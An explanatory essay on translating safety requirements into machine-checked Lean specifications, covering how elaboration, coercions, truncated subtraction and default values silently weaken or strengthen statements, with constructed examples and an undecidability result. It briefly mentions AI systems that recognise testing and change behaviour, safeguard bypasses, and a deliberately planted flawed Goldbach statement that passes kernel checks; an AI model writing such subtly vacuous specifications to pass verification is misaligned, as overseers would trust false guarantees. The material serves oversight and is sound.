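# Turning informal safety requirements into machine-checkable specifications: lessons from formalized mathematics

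## What a machine-checked proof establishes, and what it leaves to the specification

A formal specification states what a system must do, or must never do, in a language exact enough for a computer to reason about. A computer can check that a program meets its specification far more reliably than a human reader can, but it cannot check that the specification matches what people meant. Somebody has to translate the requirement from English into the formal language, and no later check will catch an error made in that step. Mathematicians have been translating definitions and theorems into such languages for years, and since 2025 AI systems have taken over much of this work.

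### Statements, proofs and the kernel

The tool for this work is the proof assistant, software such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle that checks definitions, statements and proofs written in a formal language. Much of the software helps people write proofs, and nobody has to trust that part because a small component, the kernel, checks each finished proof against the rules of the logic. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (Avigad, Ganor and colleagues, 2026) explains that if faulty automation produces an invalid proof, the kernel will reject it.

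A statement and its proof are separate objects, and Lean can compile a statement that is false. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard states in Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. The statement compiles and looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes a = b = c = 0 a counterexample. This mistake does little harm, since no proof of the statement will compile and anyone who tries to write one will get stuck. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than its author intended is harder to notice because the proof still compiles.

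Lean also lets users postpone a proof by writing `sorry` instead. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, do this with the inequality √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2 for non-negative a and b, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. In a long project, a user can find missing proofs by asking Lean to list the axioms that a theorem depends on, where a missing proof appears as `sorryAx`. Hanson (2026), in *Why does this declaration use `sorry`?*, found `sorryAx` listed for a theorem even though nobody had typed `sorry` in its proof.

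Most statements use terms that somebody has to define first. Lean users take many of their definitions from Mathlib, Lean's main human-reviewed library of formal mathematics. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, gives Mathlib as the main reason for choosing Lean. Where Mathlib lacks the definitions, even a statement can become very long. In a post on Xena, Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, from algebraic geometry, that even without a proof needs more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. The kernel cannot check whether those lines define the right things. Avigad and colleagues point out that if the operation named `mul` is not multiplication of integers, a proof that `mul x y = mul y x` does not establish that multiplication is commutative.

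The kernel itself can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that contained no `sorry` and that Lean's kernel accepted. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) attributes this to a programming error in how the kernel handled one kind of definition. The file also passed the main independent checker, because a week-old version of that checker had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after they received the bug report. Engineers can make such errors rarer by writing more checkers and keeping them up to date, but this doesn't help with a wrong specification, because every checker would check the same wrong statement.

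### One requirement, from an English sentence to a kernel check

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services for writing access rules. Permit policies grant access and forbid policies take it away. For example, a company might permit owners to do anything with their own documents, and forbid everyone to edit documents in the trash folder. When both kinds of policy apply to a request, the English requirement reads: "If any forbid policy is satisfied, the request is denied."

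To make this checkable, the Cedar team first needed a formal description of what the sentence is about. They wrote Cedar's authorizer, the component that decides on requests, as a short Lean function, which Shah (2024) prints in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*. The function collects the satisfied forbid and permit policies, then tests `if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty`. It allows the request if it found no forbids and at least one permit, and otherwise denies it.

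The requirement then becomes a theorem about that function. In ordinary logical notation, for every request r, every store e of data about users and documents, and every collection P of policies:

```
(∃ p ∈ P : effect(p) = forbid ∧ satisfied(p, r, e))  →  isAuthorized(r, e, P) = deny
```

The proof described in AWS's *Lean Into Verified Software Development* is short. It assumes that a forbid policy is satisfied, replaces the name `isAuthorized` with its definition, and uses Lean's simplifier with an auxiliary theorem to complete the argument. Lean translates the proof into its core language, and the kernel checks the result. Checking every proof in the project and compiling the models takes about three minutes.

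Machines check everything from the formula onward, but people have to read the English sentence and the formula and agree that they match. Here they could reasonably disagree, because the formula depends on the word "satisfied". Evaluating a Cedar policy can give true, false, or an error, and it gives an error if, for instance, a condition mentions `resource.pwner` and no such attribute exists. According to Cedar's security documentation, the authorizer ignores any policy that produces an error. Suppose an administrator forbids editing in some folder but misspells an attribute in the condition. The authorizer ignores the prohibition and allows the edit under the owner's permit policy, and the theorem is still true because no forbid policy was satisfied.

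AWS documents the rule, and Cedar comes with a validator that catches misspelled attributes if the user supplies a schema of the data. But someone who knew only the English sentence might well have expected a broken prohibition to block access, and the sentence would describe that design just as well.

The theorem also covers only the Lean model, while the production code is in Rust. To check that the two agree, Disselkoen and colleagues compare them on millions of random inputs. They found 21 bugs through this and related testing, and four more while working on the proofs, including a definition that could send the validator into an endless loop.

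### Who fills in what the text leaves out

Autoformalization is the translation of natural language into a formal language by an AI system. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) reviews 81 papers and offers a definition that also works outside mathematics. It defines formalization as turning an informal expression into a valid formal one that is equivalent to it under some criterion E, and autoformalization as a computing system doing this automatically. E specifies which aspects of meaning must match for the task, and a formalization is faithful when they do. Because E concerns the meaning of ordinary language, Mensfelt and colleagues pair it with a second criterion V, a test that approximates E and that a computer can run. Checking that the formal text compiles is one such test, but a weak one, as Buzzard's false version of Fermat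 shows.

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of formalization. In the first, somebody has already stated the theorem faithfully in Lean, and the AI system only has to turn an informal proof into one that Lean accepts. In the second, which Bastounis and colleagues consider much harder, the system has to translate a whole text, including its definitions and statements, without changing its meaning. Writing a specification from a safety requirement is a task of the second kind, because the person with the requirement does not yet have a faithful formal statement.

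Any such translation has to supply details that the original leaves out. In *Elaboration in Dependent Type Theory*, de Moura, Avigad and colleagues (2015) use the word "elaboration" for turning a partially specified expression into a completely precise one, a step that Lean performs itself. When Buzzard typed his version of Fermat, he did not specify what type of number the 3 is, or which of Lean's many power operations `^` stands for. Lean worked both out by fixed rules. According to its language reference, Lean also keeps a side table, the "info trees", that links each piece of the user's text to the elaborator's output for it, so that a user can select an expression in the editor and see how Lean interpreted it.

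Buzzard, not Lean, chose the natural numbers as the range of a, b and c, before there was any Lean text to elaborate. An AI system that formalizes a requirement makes similar decisions by judgment, such as whether a range includes zero, or whether "respond within a day" counts from when the message is sent or when somebody opens it. By the time the proof assistant checks the file, these decisions look like everything else in it, and no table links them back to the English words. They may also vary between runs, since Mensfelt and colleagues note that a system may give different formal outputs for the same input.

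A silent choice is a decision that affects the specification's meaning but that nobody reports to the person whose requirement it is. Human formalizers also make silent choices, but they usually make fewer per day, and one can ask them about those choices.

### Why some AI safety researchers want machine-checkable requirements

Interest in formal requirements for AI systems predates easy formal proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to show that these are safe, as builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do, and that testing alone cannot show it. Testers can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A test also supports conclusions only about conditions like those of the test, which is a problem if a system can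 recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, in the terms of that model. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification relative to the world model or, if it cannot, bounds the probability that the system fails to meet it.

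Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so one can attach numbers to them. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. A policy that provably meets its specification in the model will then meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a thousand steps, this lower bound is only about 37 percent. The bound applies to the specification as written and doesn't account for the chance that it misstates what people wanted.

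Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some safety requirements are hard to specify. They write that engineers routinely produce specifications for collision avoidance in robots, but that a rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to specify, because whether advice does harm depends on a great many facts about the world and people disagree about what counts as harm. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and rank ways of obtaining specifications on a scale from 0 (no specification) to 7 (a complete encoding of everything humans might want). At level 2, a black-box AI system interprets a specification written in natural language. At level 5, AI systems write the specification and humans audit every part of it. If an AI system writes a formal specification that nobody audits, the result is arguably closer to level 2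 than it appears, because a black box has still interpreted the English, though only once and in advance.

By 2026 the same idea had a second use, which was to help people supervise AI work they could not follow line by line. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The proof is long and beyond most readers, but the statement is short, so a human has to verify only that the Lean statement expresses the theorem, and the kernel checks the proof. This leaves the human far less to check, but the kernel cannot detect a mistake in that one step, and the essay concedes that a valid proof of a wrong statement is worse than no proof.

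### The price of proof in 2026

In 2024 the verifier looked like the part of the guaranteed safe scheme that would take the most work. Dalrymple and colleagues called formal verification hard even for relatively simple programs, and hoped that progress in automated reasoning would help. The most complex proof in the Cedar project, 4,686 lines long, took 18 person-days. Formalizing research mathematics took far more work. Lee (2026) recounts in *(auto)formalization, but why* that the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which a large group of volunteers checked a theorem that Peter Scholze was anxious about, ran from December 2020 to July 2022. Asher (2026) recalls in *Formalize everything, now!* that in 2024 Buzzard had just received about £934,000 for five years' work on formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, and that the project aimed only to reduce the proof to results known in the 1980s.

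Anthropic's AI formalized a proof of the whole theorem in September 2026, in 13 million lines of Lean. More telling, perhaps, is how little an individual now needs. On 4 October 2026 the mathematician Armstrong (2026), in *Autoformalization is now very easy*, listed what he and his collaborators had formalized in the previous two or three weeks:

| Result | Lines of Lean | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Caffarelli–Kohn–Nirenberg theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow | 414,000 | about 48 hours |
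| Two further regularity theorems for the same equations | 208,000 | about 48 hours |
| A 145-page paper by Armstrong and Vicol on anomalous diffusion | 270,000 | about 36 hours |
| A paper by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol on Navier–Stokes solutions | 87,000 | 1–2 days |
| A paper by Armstrong, Kuusi and Loher on homogenization | 381,000 | not stated |

Line counts are a poor measure of mathematical content, and AI agents have little reason to be brief, but the change is still enormous. Armstrong's setup is a $200 subscription to Claude or ChatGPT, ideally both, and a server with many processors. One AI agent directs up to twelve others. The cheapest agents write much of the Lean code and get about 80 percent of it right, and stronger models fix the errors. In the prompts that Armstrong prints, the human contributes a few paragraphs of instructions and a folder of papers.

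Machine-checked proofs are beginning to cover software too. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) reports that a general-purpose AI system converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. The theorem applies only to data smaller than 1024³ bytes, about a gigabyte. De Moura's one-line English summary, on the same slide as the theorem, mentions every compression level but omits the size limit, so a manager who reads only the summary would not learn of it.

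When a proof took months, the people writing it worked with the definitions throughout and had many chances to notice a wrong one. Armstrong's agents can finish in two days without anyone reading most of what they wrote. Early in a project, he has the main theorems and key lemmas stated in Lean and "frozen", so that no agent can later alter a claim to make it easier to prove. But if a statement did not match the intended claim when it was frozen, the agents will go on to prove the wrong statement.

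So someone has to read the statements with suspicion. Liehr and colleagues, who treat the proof code in such projects as disposable, trained their research group to do this with a game. They asked a language model for two Lean versions of the same theorem, one straight from Mathlib and the other with a subtle error, and then tried to identify the flawed one.

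## How unstated details enter a formal statement: constructed examples

To find the flawed version in that game, a player has to know what a short line of Lean leaves out. The Lean community's guide to elaboration uses the line `λ x y z, f (x + y) z`, which describes a function of three inputs. The line omits the types of x, y and z, doesn't specify which addition `+` stands for, and may leave out other arguments that `f` needs. Much of what Lean's elaborator adds is routine, but some of it changes what the statement claims.

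Such a change can make a formal statement too weak, so that it allows something the requirement forbids, or too strong, so that it forbids something the requirement allows.

### What Lean adds to a short line

Lean parses a file, expands abbreviations, elaborates the result into a much simpler core language, and hands that to the kernel, according to *Elaboration and Compilation* in The Lean Language Reference. So the kernel checks the expanded text, which can look quite unlike what the user typed. *Interacting with Lean*, a chapter of Theorem Proving in Lean 4, the official tutorial, prints the expansion of `2 + 2 = 4`. Even without its most technical parts, it reads:

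```
@Eq Nat (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat) 2 2) 4
```

`Nat`, Lean's name for the type of natural numbers, appears five times, though the user never typed it. Lean added it because numerals have no fixed type. Lean infers their type from the surrounding text and, according to *Numeric Literals* in The Lean Language Reference, defaults to the natural numbers if the text gives no other information.

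This default matters because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero. Lean's *Natural numbers*, an older manual page, includes `5 - 10 = 0` as a theorem, which Lean proves by computation, while `(5:Int) - 10` gives −5. A function can also determine the type of the numbers passed to it. The same page defines f(x) = x − 1 on the integers. On its own, `3 - 5` is 0, but `f (3 - 5)` gives −3 because f takes integers, so Lean treats 3 and 5 as integers too.

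Users can change the default. In *Numeric literals*, a thread on Lean's discussion forum, Massot (2025) asked how to make Lean treat every numeral in a file as a real number for teaching. Another user replied with a three-line declaration that does this for whole numbers. In a file with this declaration, `5 - 10 = 0` is a false statement about real numbers.

Functions can also have implicit arguments, which the user does not write. Equality takes a type and two things of that type, and Lean infers the type from the other two arguments. This is mostly harmless because usually only one type fits. It is riskier for Lean to add implicit arguments for undeclared names. *Theorem Proving in Lean 4* describes a feature that does this for any unknown name in the header of a definition or theorem. Ma's (2026) lecture slides, *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, give the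 example of `sin (2 * pi * x)`. Mathlib's constant is called `Real.pi`, so Lean may treat a bare `pi` as a variable, and the theorem is then a statement about every number that `pi` could stand for.

Suppose a vehicle's specification should contain `speed ≤ maxSpeed`, but somebody types `speed ≤ maxSped`. With `autoImplicit` on, the theorem states that the speed is at most *every* number, which, over the natural numbers, is true only of a stationary vehicle. Such a typo can make a theorem too strong but never too weak, because a claim about all values includes the intended one. Usually nobody will be able to prove the theorem, and the failed attempt will expose the typo. Users can also turn the feature off with `set_option autoImplicit false`, so that the misspelled name produces an error.

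Coercions are harder to spot. The documentation for Lean's *Init.Coe* library file describes a coercion as an "invisible function" that Lean inserts to fix what would otherwise be a type error. *Coercions* in The Lean Language Reference gives the example of converting a natural number to an integer where the context requires one. Without coercions, the user would get an error message and have to decide what they meant.

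A coercion can often go in more than one place. If x and y are natural numbers and the context of `x + y` requires an integer, Lean could convert both numbers and then add them, or add them first and convert the sum. Both orders give the same answer for addition, but not always for subtraction. Duchon (2024), in *Coercions from Nat to Int*, tried `(3 - 4) + 2` with 3 and 4 as natural numbers and 2 as an integer. He expected Lean to subtract first, get 0, and finish with 2. Lean returned 1 because it converted 3 and 4 to integers before subtracting. When he replaced the minus sign with `Nat.sub`, the natural-number operation, he got 2.

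More experienced users explained the rule to Duchon. For the basic arithmetic operators, Lean collects the whole arithmetic expression, finds a type that every part can convert to, and converts the smallest parts to that type. It cannot convert anything inside a part that it has already elaborated, such as `Nat.sub 3 4`. Other operators follow different rules.

The rules also change over time. Carneiro (2022) reported in May that Lean rejected the statement `a = b - c` when a was an integer and b and c were natural numbers. De Moura changed the elaborator the next day, and Lean now accepts the statement and converts b and c to integers before subtracting. For b = 3 and c = 5, the statement therefore means a = −2. If de Moura had chosen to convert the difference instead, it would have meant a = 0.

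Symbols such as `≤` get their meaning from type class instances. A type class is a kind of interface, such as "types that have a ≤", and an instance fills it in for one type. In an example from Theorem Proving in Lean 4, an instance defines `≤` on lists to mean that the first list is a prefix of the second, so [1, 2] ≤ [1, 2, 3] holds and [1, 3] ≤ [1, 2, 3] does not. Unless its author marks it as local, the instance also applies in every file that imports the one containing it.

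A requirement that an audit log only ever grows might be written as `log t ≤ log (t + 1)`. If `≤` means "is a prefix of", nobody can alter old entries. But if an instance in some imported file makes `≤` compare lengths, the same line allows a log of [login, delete] to become [login, logout].

The tutorial also defines a three-part notation under which `a + b + c` means a + b − c, so `1 + 2 + 3` evaluates to 0. Lean's parser uses the longest pattern that fits, so the new notation overrides ordinary addition whenever three terms appear in a row, while `1 + 2` is still 3. Nobody would do this in good faith, but *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) mentions the theoretical possibility that somebody could "hack" mathematics by subtly manipulating key definitions in a library such as Mathlib.

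The command `set_option pp.all true` makes Lean print everything its elaborator has inserted, though for a long statement the output is far longer than most people will read. Lean has no command that shows why someone chose natural numbers.

### Fermat and Goldbach

Buzzard's false version of Fermat's Last Theorem fails because of that kind of choice. Klowden and Tao point out that the usual English statement also refers to natural numbers but relies on an unstated convention that they start at 1. If zero is allowed, 0³ + 5³ = 5³ is a counterexample. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the Lean version.

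Klowden and Tao consider what could happen if somebody asks an AI system to settle whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true, not just to prove it. A system that allows zeros can prove the theorem false, and the kernel will certify the proof.

The mistake makes the theorem too strong, because it now covers cases that Fermat excluded. But if somebody uses the statement as an assumption, the same mistake makes their result too weak. Mathematicians often prove results of the form "if conjecture C holds, then so does D". If the formal version of C is false by accident, the implication is true whether or not D is, so a proof of it gives no information about D.

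In December 2026 an experiment showed how little it takes to weaken a famous statement. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, took the version for even numbers from 6 up, with two odd primes, and deliberately wrote a misleading Lean statement of it. He kept Lean's ordinary arithmetic and the genuine definition of a prime, and added no axioms and no `sorry`. His one change was to replace the equation with a difference equal to zero. With ∸ for subtraction that stops at zero, it comes to this:

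```
intended:    for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p, q with   p + q = n
submitted:   for every even n ≥ 6 there are odd primes p, q with   (p + q) ∸ n = 0
```

The two lines are equivalent in school algebra, but with truncated subtraction, (p + q) ∸ n is 0 whenever p + q is *at most* n. The pair (3, 3) has the sum 6, so it satisfies the second line for every n from 6 up, and the proof only has to name that pair. Reversing the subtraction would not have helped, because n ∸ (p + q) is 0 for any two primes that are large enough. Requiring both differences to be 0 gives back the equation.

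Karazoupis submitted the file to Comparator Live, a tool from the Lean project, and all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof. This result was correct because the statement is true. He then tested the pair against the original claim with exact integers. For a target of 20, for example, 3 + 3 misses by 14. The pair failed for 999,997 of the 999,998 even numbers from 6 to two million and worked only for 6.

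Karazoupis planted the flaw himself, so the experiment shows that such a statement can pass, but not how often people or AI systems write one by accident. The statement is one line long, and a reader who knows how Lean subtracts would probably catch the flaw. I would be less confident of a reader catching the same subtraction inside the thousands of lines of definitions behind some formal statements, where auditors have found accidental errors.

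### The same mechanisms in safety requirements

The requirements below are illustrations and do not come from any real system. The first one is "The remaining budget is never negative", for an AI agent that can spend money. A direct translation is `budget - spent ≥ 0`, and natural numbers look like a sensible type, since neither the budget nor the spending can be below zero. Suppose that the budget is 100 and the agent has spent 250:

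| Formal version | With 100 and 250 | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| `budget - spent ≥ 0`, natural numbers | 0 ≥ 0 | yes |
| `(budget : ℤ) - spent ≥ 0`, integers | −150 ≥ 0 | no |
| `remaining` defined as `budget - spent` in natural numbers, then `(remaining : ℤ) ≥ 0` | 0 ≥ 0 | yes |
| `spent ≤ budget`, either type | 250 ≤ 100 | no |

The first version holds for any two numbers, because no natural number is below zero. It is a vacuous specification, which means that a system satisfies it for a trivial reason and that satisfying it shows nothing about the system. The third version is Duchon's puzzle again. The conversion to integers is meant to fix the problem, but it comes after the subtraction and so changes nothing.

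Testing similar requirements might not reveal the mistake. "At least 10 must remain", written as `budget - spent ≥ 10`, is correct over the natural numbers, because an overspent budget gives 0, which is less than 10. "Overspending never exceeds 20", written as `spent - budget ≤ 20`, is also correct. An engineer could use the same subtraction in several requirements and get a wrong result only where the limit is zero.

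Division has a similar convention. *Natural Numbers* in The Lean Language Reference gives 5 / 0 as 0, and 21 / 5 as 4 because Lean drops the remainder. Suppose someone writes the requirement "The system fails at most once per thousand hours of testing" as `1000 * failures / hours ≤ 1`. If nobody has tested the system, hours is 0, so the computed failure rate is 0 and the system passes. It would pass even if the records showed five failures.

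The dropped remainder causes a second error. A system with 39 failures in 20,000 hours has a rate of 1.95 per thousand hours, nearly twice the limit, but Lean computes 39,000 / 20,000 as 1, so the system passes. Using real numbers would fix the rounding, but the untested system would still pass because Mathlib also sets division by zero to 0 for real numbers. Writing `1000 * failures ≤ hours` avoids division and rejects the five failures, but it still accepts a system with no failures and no testing. Whether it should depends on the requirement, which probably needs a minimum number of test hours that is missing from the English sentence.

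Arithmetic is not involved in the next example, "Every alarm is acknowledged by an operator." The sentence has two readings:

```
∀ alarm a, ∃ operator o:   o acknowledges a
∃ operator o, ∀ alarm a:   o acknowledges a
```

The first formula requires each alarm to be acknowledged by some operator, who may be a different person each time, while the second requires a single operator to acknowledge all of them. If Kim acknowledges the first alarm of the night and Lee the second, the first formula holds and the second fails. Most people would read the sentence in the first sense, which makes the second formula too strong. But a plant that wants one accountable person per shift may well mean the second, in which case the first formula is too weak. On a night without alarms, the first formula holds even if the control room is empty, whereas the second still requires an operator to exist.

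Lean has no rule for choosing between these readings. Whoever writes the formula has to put one quantifier before the other, and may not notice that this is a choice. Both formulas also leave out how soon the operator must respond.

A requirement can also become vacuous if nothing satisfies its condition. For example, "If the pressure exceeds 300, the relief valve opens" might be written as `∀ t, pressure t > 300 → valveOpen t`. If the formal model stores each pressure reading as an 8-bit number between 0 and 255, the condition is never true, and even a system whose valve is welded shut meets the specification. Engineers can test for this by checking whether any state of the model satisfies the condition.

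The outcome again depends on what gets converted. If the translator converts the readings to natural numbers before comparing them with 300, the requirement is vacuous. If the translator instead converts 300 to an 8-bit number, it becomes 300 − 256 = 44, because Lean's conversion wraps around on overflow, according to The Lean Language Reference. The valve must then open at any pressure above 44, which is far too strong a requirement.

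### Choosing among legitimate definitions

In most of the cases so far, one version is plainly wrong once somebody points it out, but a translator may also have to choose between definitions that are all correct. Ma lists six possible readings of "the integral of f from a to b", including the Riemann integral, which cuts the area under a curve into thin vertical strips, the more general Lebesgue integral, and an oriented integral that changes sign when a and b are swapped. For most functions engineers work with, the Riemann and Lebesgue integrals give the same number.

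A function can have an improper Riemann integral over an infinite range but no Lebesgue integral. Ma's example is sin x / x from 1 to infinity. The curve consists of humps that alternate above and below the axis and get smaller, so the running total approaches a limit, and the improper Riemann integral exists. The Lebesgue integral exists only if the total is still finite when all the humps count as positive. The hump between kπ and (k + 1)π has an area of at least 2/((k + 1)π), and those areas add up like 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows without limit. So "sin x / x is integrable from 1 to infinity" is true if "integrable" refers to the improper Riemann integral and false if it refers to the Lebesgue integral.

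Mathlib contains both kinds of integral, and its usual notation refers to an oriented one built on the Lebesgue theory. The orientation could matter for a limit on radiation exposure. Suppose the limit is 10 units and a worker receives 2 units an hour from hour 8 to hour 16, for a total of 16. If the translator swaps the endpoints, the integral is −16, so the worker's exposure is counted as within the limit.

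Lean's `deriv` must return a value at every point, so it returns 0 where a function has no derivative, much as division by zero returns a default value. Ma's example is a step function H that is 0 for negative numbers and 1 from zero onward. It jumps at zero, so it has no derivative there, but `deriv H 0 = 0` is true in Lean. If an engineer wrote "the temperature is steady at time t" as `deriv T t = 0`, a sudden jump in temperature at t would satisfy it. Mathlib's alternative, `HasDerivAt T 0 t`, asserts that the derivative exists and equals 0.

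Outside mathematics, ordinary words often leave the same kind of choice open. In the requirement "The average response time is at most two seconds", "average" could refer to the mean or the median. If five responses take 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 seconds, the mean is 4 seconds and the median is 1, so the system fails under the first definition and passes under the second. Both definitions are legitimate, but a translator who picks the median without mentioning it has made an unstated choice that determines the result.

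### Kinds of silent choice

Ma's slides list common failures, including statements that are too weak or too strong, quantifiers in the wrong order and the wrong choice of definition. The list puts extra hypotheses under "too strong", but by the definitions used here they make a statement too weak, because the theorem claims less even though anyone using it has to establish more.

The table classifies the examples by what the source text left open and who or what settled it. Responsibility is often shared. In the budget example, the translator chose the natural numbers, and the designers of Lean's library had already defined the result of 100 − 250.

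| What was unstated | What was supplied | Who or what supplied it | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Fermat's numbers include zero | Zero included | Author chose the type; Lean's library starts it at 0 | Too strong, and false |
| What an undeclared name such as `maxSped` refers to | Any value at all | Elaborator | Too strong |
| Where to convert natural numbers to integers | Before or after subtracting | Elaborator, or the author through an intermediate definition | Too weak in the budget example; depends on the formula elsewhere |
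| How to express equality in the Goldbach statement | A truncated difference of zero | Karazoupis, on purpose, using the library's subtraction | Too weak |
| What remains when spending exceeds the budget | 0 | Translator chose the type; library defines subtraction | Too weak, and vacuous |
| The failure rate after zero test hours | 0 | Library's definition of division | Too weak |
| What `≤` means for two logs | Comparison by length | Author of an instance, perhaps in another file | Too weak if old entries must stay unchanged |
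| Whether one operator must acknowledge every alarm | An order of quantifiers | Translator | Too strong or too weak, depending on the intended reading |
| Which pressures the model can represent | 0 to 255 | Whoever designed the model | Too weak, and vacuous |
| Which integral applies to sin x / x | The Lebesgue integral | Translator, from the library's definitions | Too strong if the improper integral was meant |
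| The derivative at a jump | 0 | Library's default value | Too weak |
| Which average applies to response times | The median | Translator | Too weak if the mean was meant, for the five times above |

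## What theory can guarantee about a translation from natural language

Anyone who relies on a translated specification would like a guarantee that it contains no wrong choices of this kind. In the October 2026 paper that also compares OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version, Bastounis and colleagues proved that no AI system can give this guarantee for every mathematical text. Their theorem applies to systems that must always either translate a text faithfully or report correctly that it has no faithful translation. A month later, *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) proved that a weaker guarantee is possible if a language model avoids one particular kind of mistake.

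### A definition that may define nothing

Bastounis and colleagues imagine a textbook whose author has a numbered list of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. The author picks one of them, p_e, and writes:

```
n_e  =  the least natural number n for which
        p_e(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k
r_e  =  1 / (n_e + 1)
```

The author then remarks that, obviously, (r_e + 1)² = r_e² + 2r_e + 1.

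This is school algebra, but it makes sense only if r_e exists. Suppose the polynomial is 2x₁ − n. For n = 0 there is a solution, x₁ = 0, but for n = 1 there is none, so n_e = 1 and r_e = 1/2. If the polynomial is instead x₁ + x₂ − n, then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n, so r_e does not exist. Bastounis and colleagues use this as their model of ambiguity. The passage has a faithful translation if and only if r_e exists, and its wording is the same either way.

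A translation can compile and still be wrong. Mathlib's `sInf` gives the least element of a set of natural numbers, but it returns 0 if the set is empty, much as division by zero returns 0. If a translator uses `sInf` for the polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n, n_e becomes 0 and r_e becomes 1, and Lean accepts the proof. An AI system that keeps revising its translation until Lean accepts it could therefore stop at a mistranslation.

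### Why no program can always tell

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank yes-or-no questions about natural numbers. A question's level depends on how many times it must alternate between "there is" and "for every". "Does this program halt?" is on the first level because it means "Is there a number of steps after which this program has stopped?" Running the program will eventually confirm that it halts, if it does, but can never confirm that it doesn't. Turing proved that no program can answer this question correctly for every program, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

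The question "Is there an input on which this program runs forever?" is on the second level. The answer is yes if *there is* an input such that, *for every* number n, the program is still running after n steps. Each level contains problems that no program can solve in every case, even if it could look up the answer to any question from the level below.

Whether n_e exists is also a second-level question: is there an n such that, for every choice of x₁, …, x_k, the polynomial is not zero? To prove that it is as hard as any question on that level, Bastounis and colleagues use the work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, which asked for a general method of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions. In outline:

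1. For any computer program, there is a polynomial equation that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine unknowns besides n are always enough, which is why the theorem assumes that k is at least 9.
2. Put this polynomial into the textbook passage. Now n_e is the smallest input on which the program runs forever, and it exists only if there is such an input.
3. A translator that could always tell whether n_e exists could therefore tell, for any program, whether it runs forever on some input. This is one of the hardest problems on the second level, so no program can always solve it, even with the halting problem solved.

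Even a solution to the halting problem would not be enough. Suppose the translator had a machine that correctly reports whether any program halts on any given input. The translator could use it to check the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on. If the program runs forever on one of them, the translator finds that input and knows that n_e exists. If there is no such input, the search never ends. The theorem shows that no other method works in every case either.

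Longer definitions produce harder questions. For example, the author could define n_e as the least n such that for every z the equation p_e(n, z, x₁, …, x_k) = 0 has a solution. Whether that number exists is a third-level question. Bastounis and colleagues prove that for every level from the second upward, there is a family of such passages whose difficulty is exactly at that level, so no level of the hierarchy covers them all. They mean this when they say that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem", where they count only problems that lie on some finite level.

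### A translator that may ask or decline

This worst-case result shows that every translator fails on some passages, which the proof constructs from arbitrary computer programs. It doesn't show that a typical passage is hard, and for x₁ + x₂ − n, one line of algebra is enough.

The theorem also assumes that the translator works alone on a fixed text. A translator that can question the author has an easier task, because noticing that "the least n for which" presupposes such an n is much easier than finding out whether one exists. The translator can ask what the passage should mean if there is none. If the author replies "assume that n_e exists", the translator can add this to the Lean statement as a hypothesis, even though neither knows whether it is true. No theorem about computation prevents this, because the author is deciding what the text should say.

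Safety requirements contain similar presuppositions. "After a failure, the system returns to the last approved version" presupposes that somebody has approved a version. If the formal model has finitely many states, a program can check whether each one has an approved version, but somebody still has to decide what the system should do when there is none.

Suppose instead that the translator cannot ask questions but may decline to answer. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that a trustworthy translator must sometimes admit that it does not know. *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, shows how much difference the option to decline can make. Its example is a patient who can receive two chemotherapy treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ units per second, and who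 needs one unit in the shortest total time. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, she should receive only the second treatment, for two seconds. But there are many ways to describe the same number, including a computer program that calculates it to any desired accuracy.

If each version of this problem comes in a single fixed wording, there is an AI system that always answers correctly. A system that must answer every equivalent wording will get infinitely many of them wrong, however much time and memory it has. But a system that may say "I don't know" can accept every wording and never give a wrong answer. Within a time limit set by its user, it either gives a correct answer with a correct explanation or declines. If the problem has only one correct answer, the system will find it when the limit is long enough.

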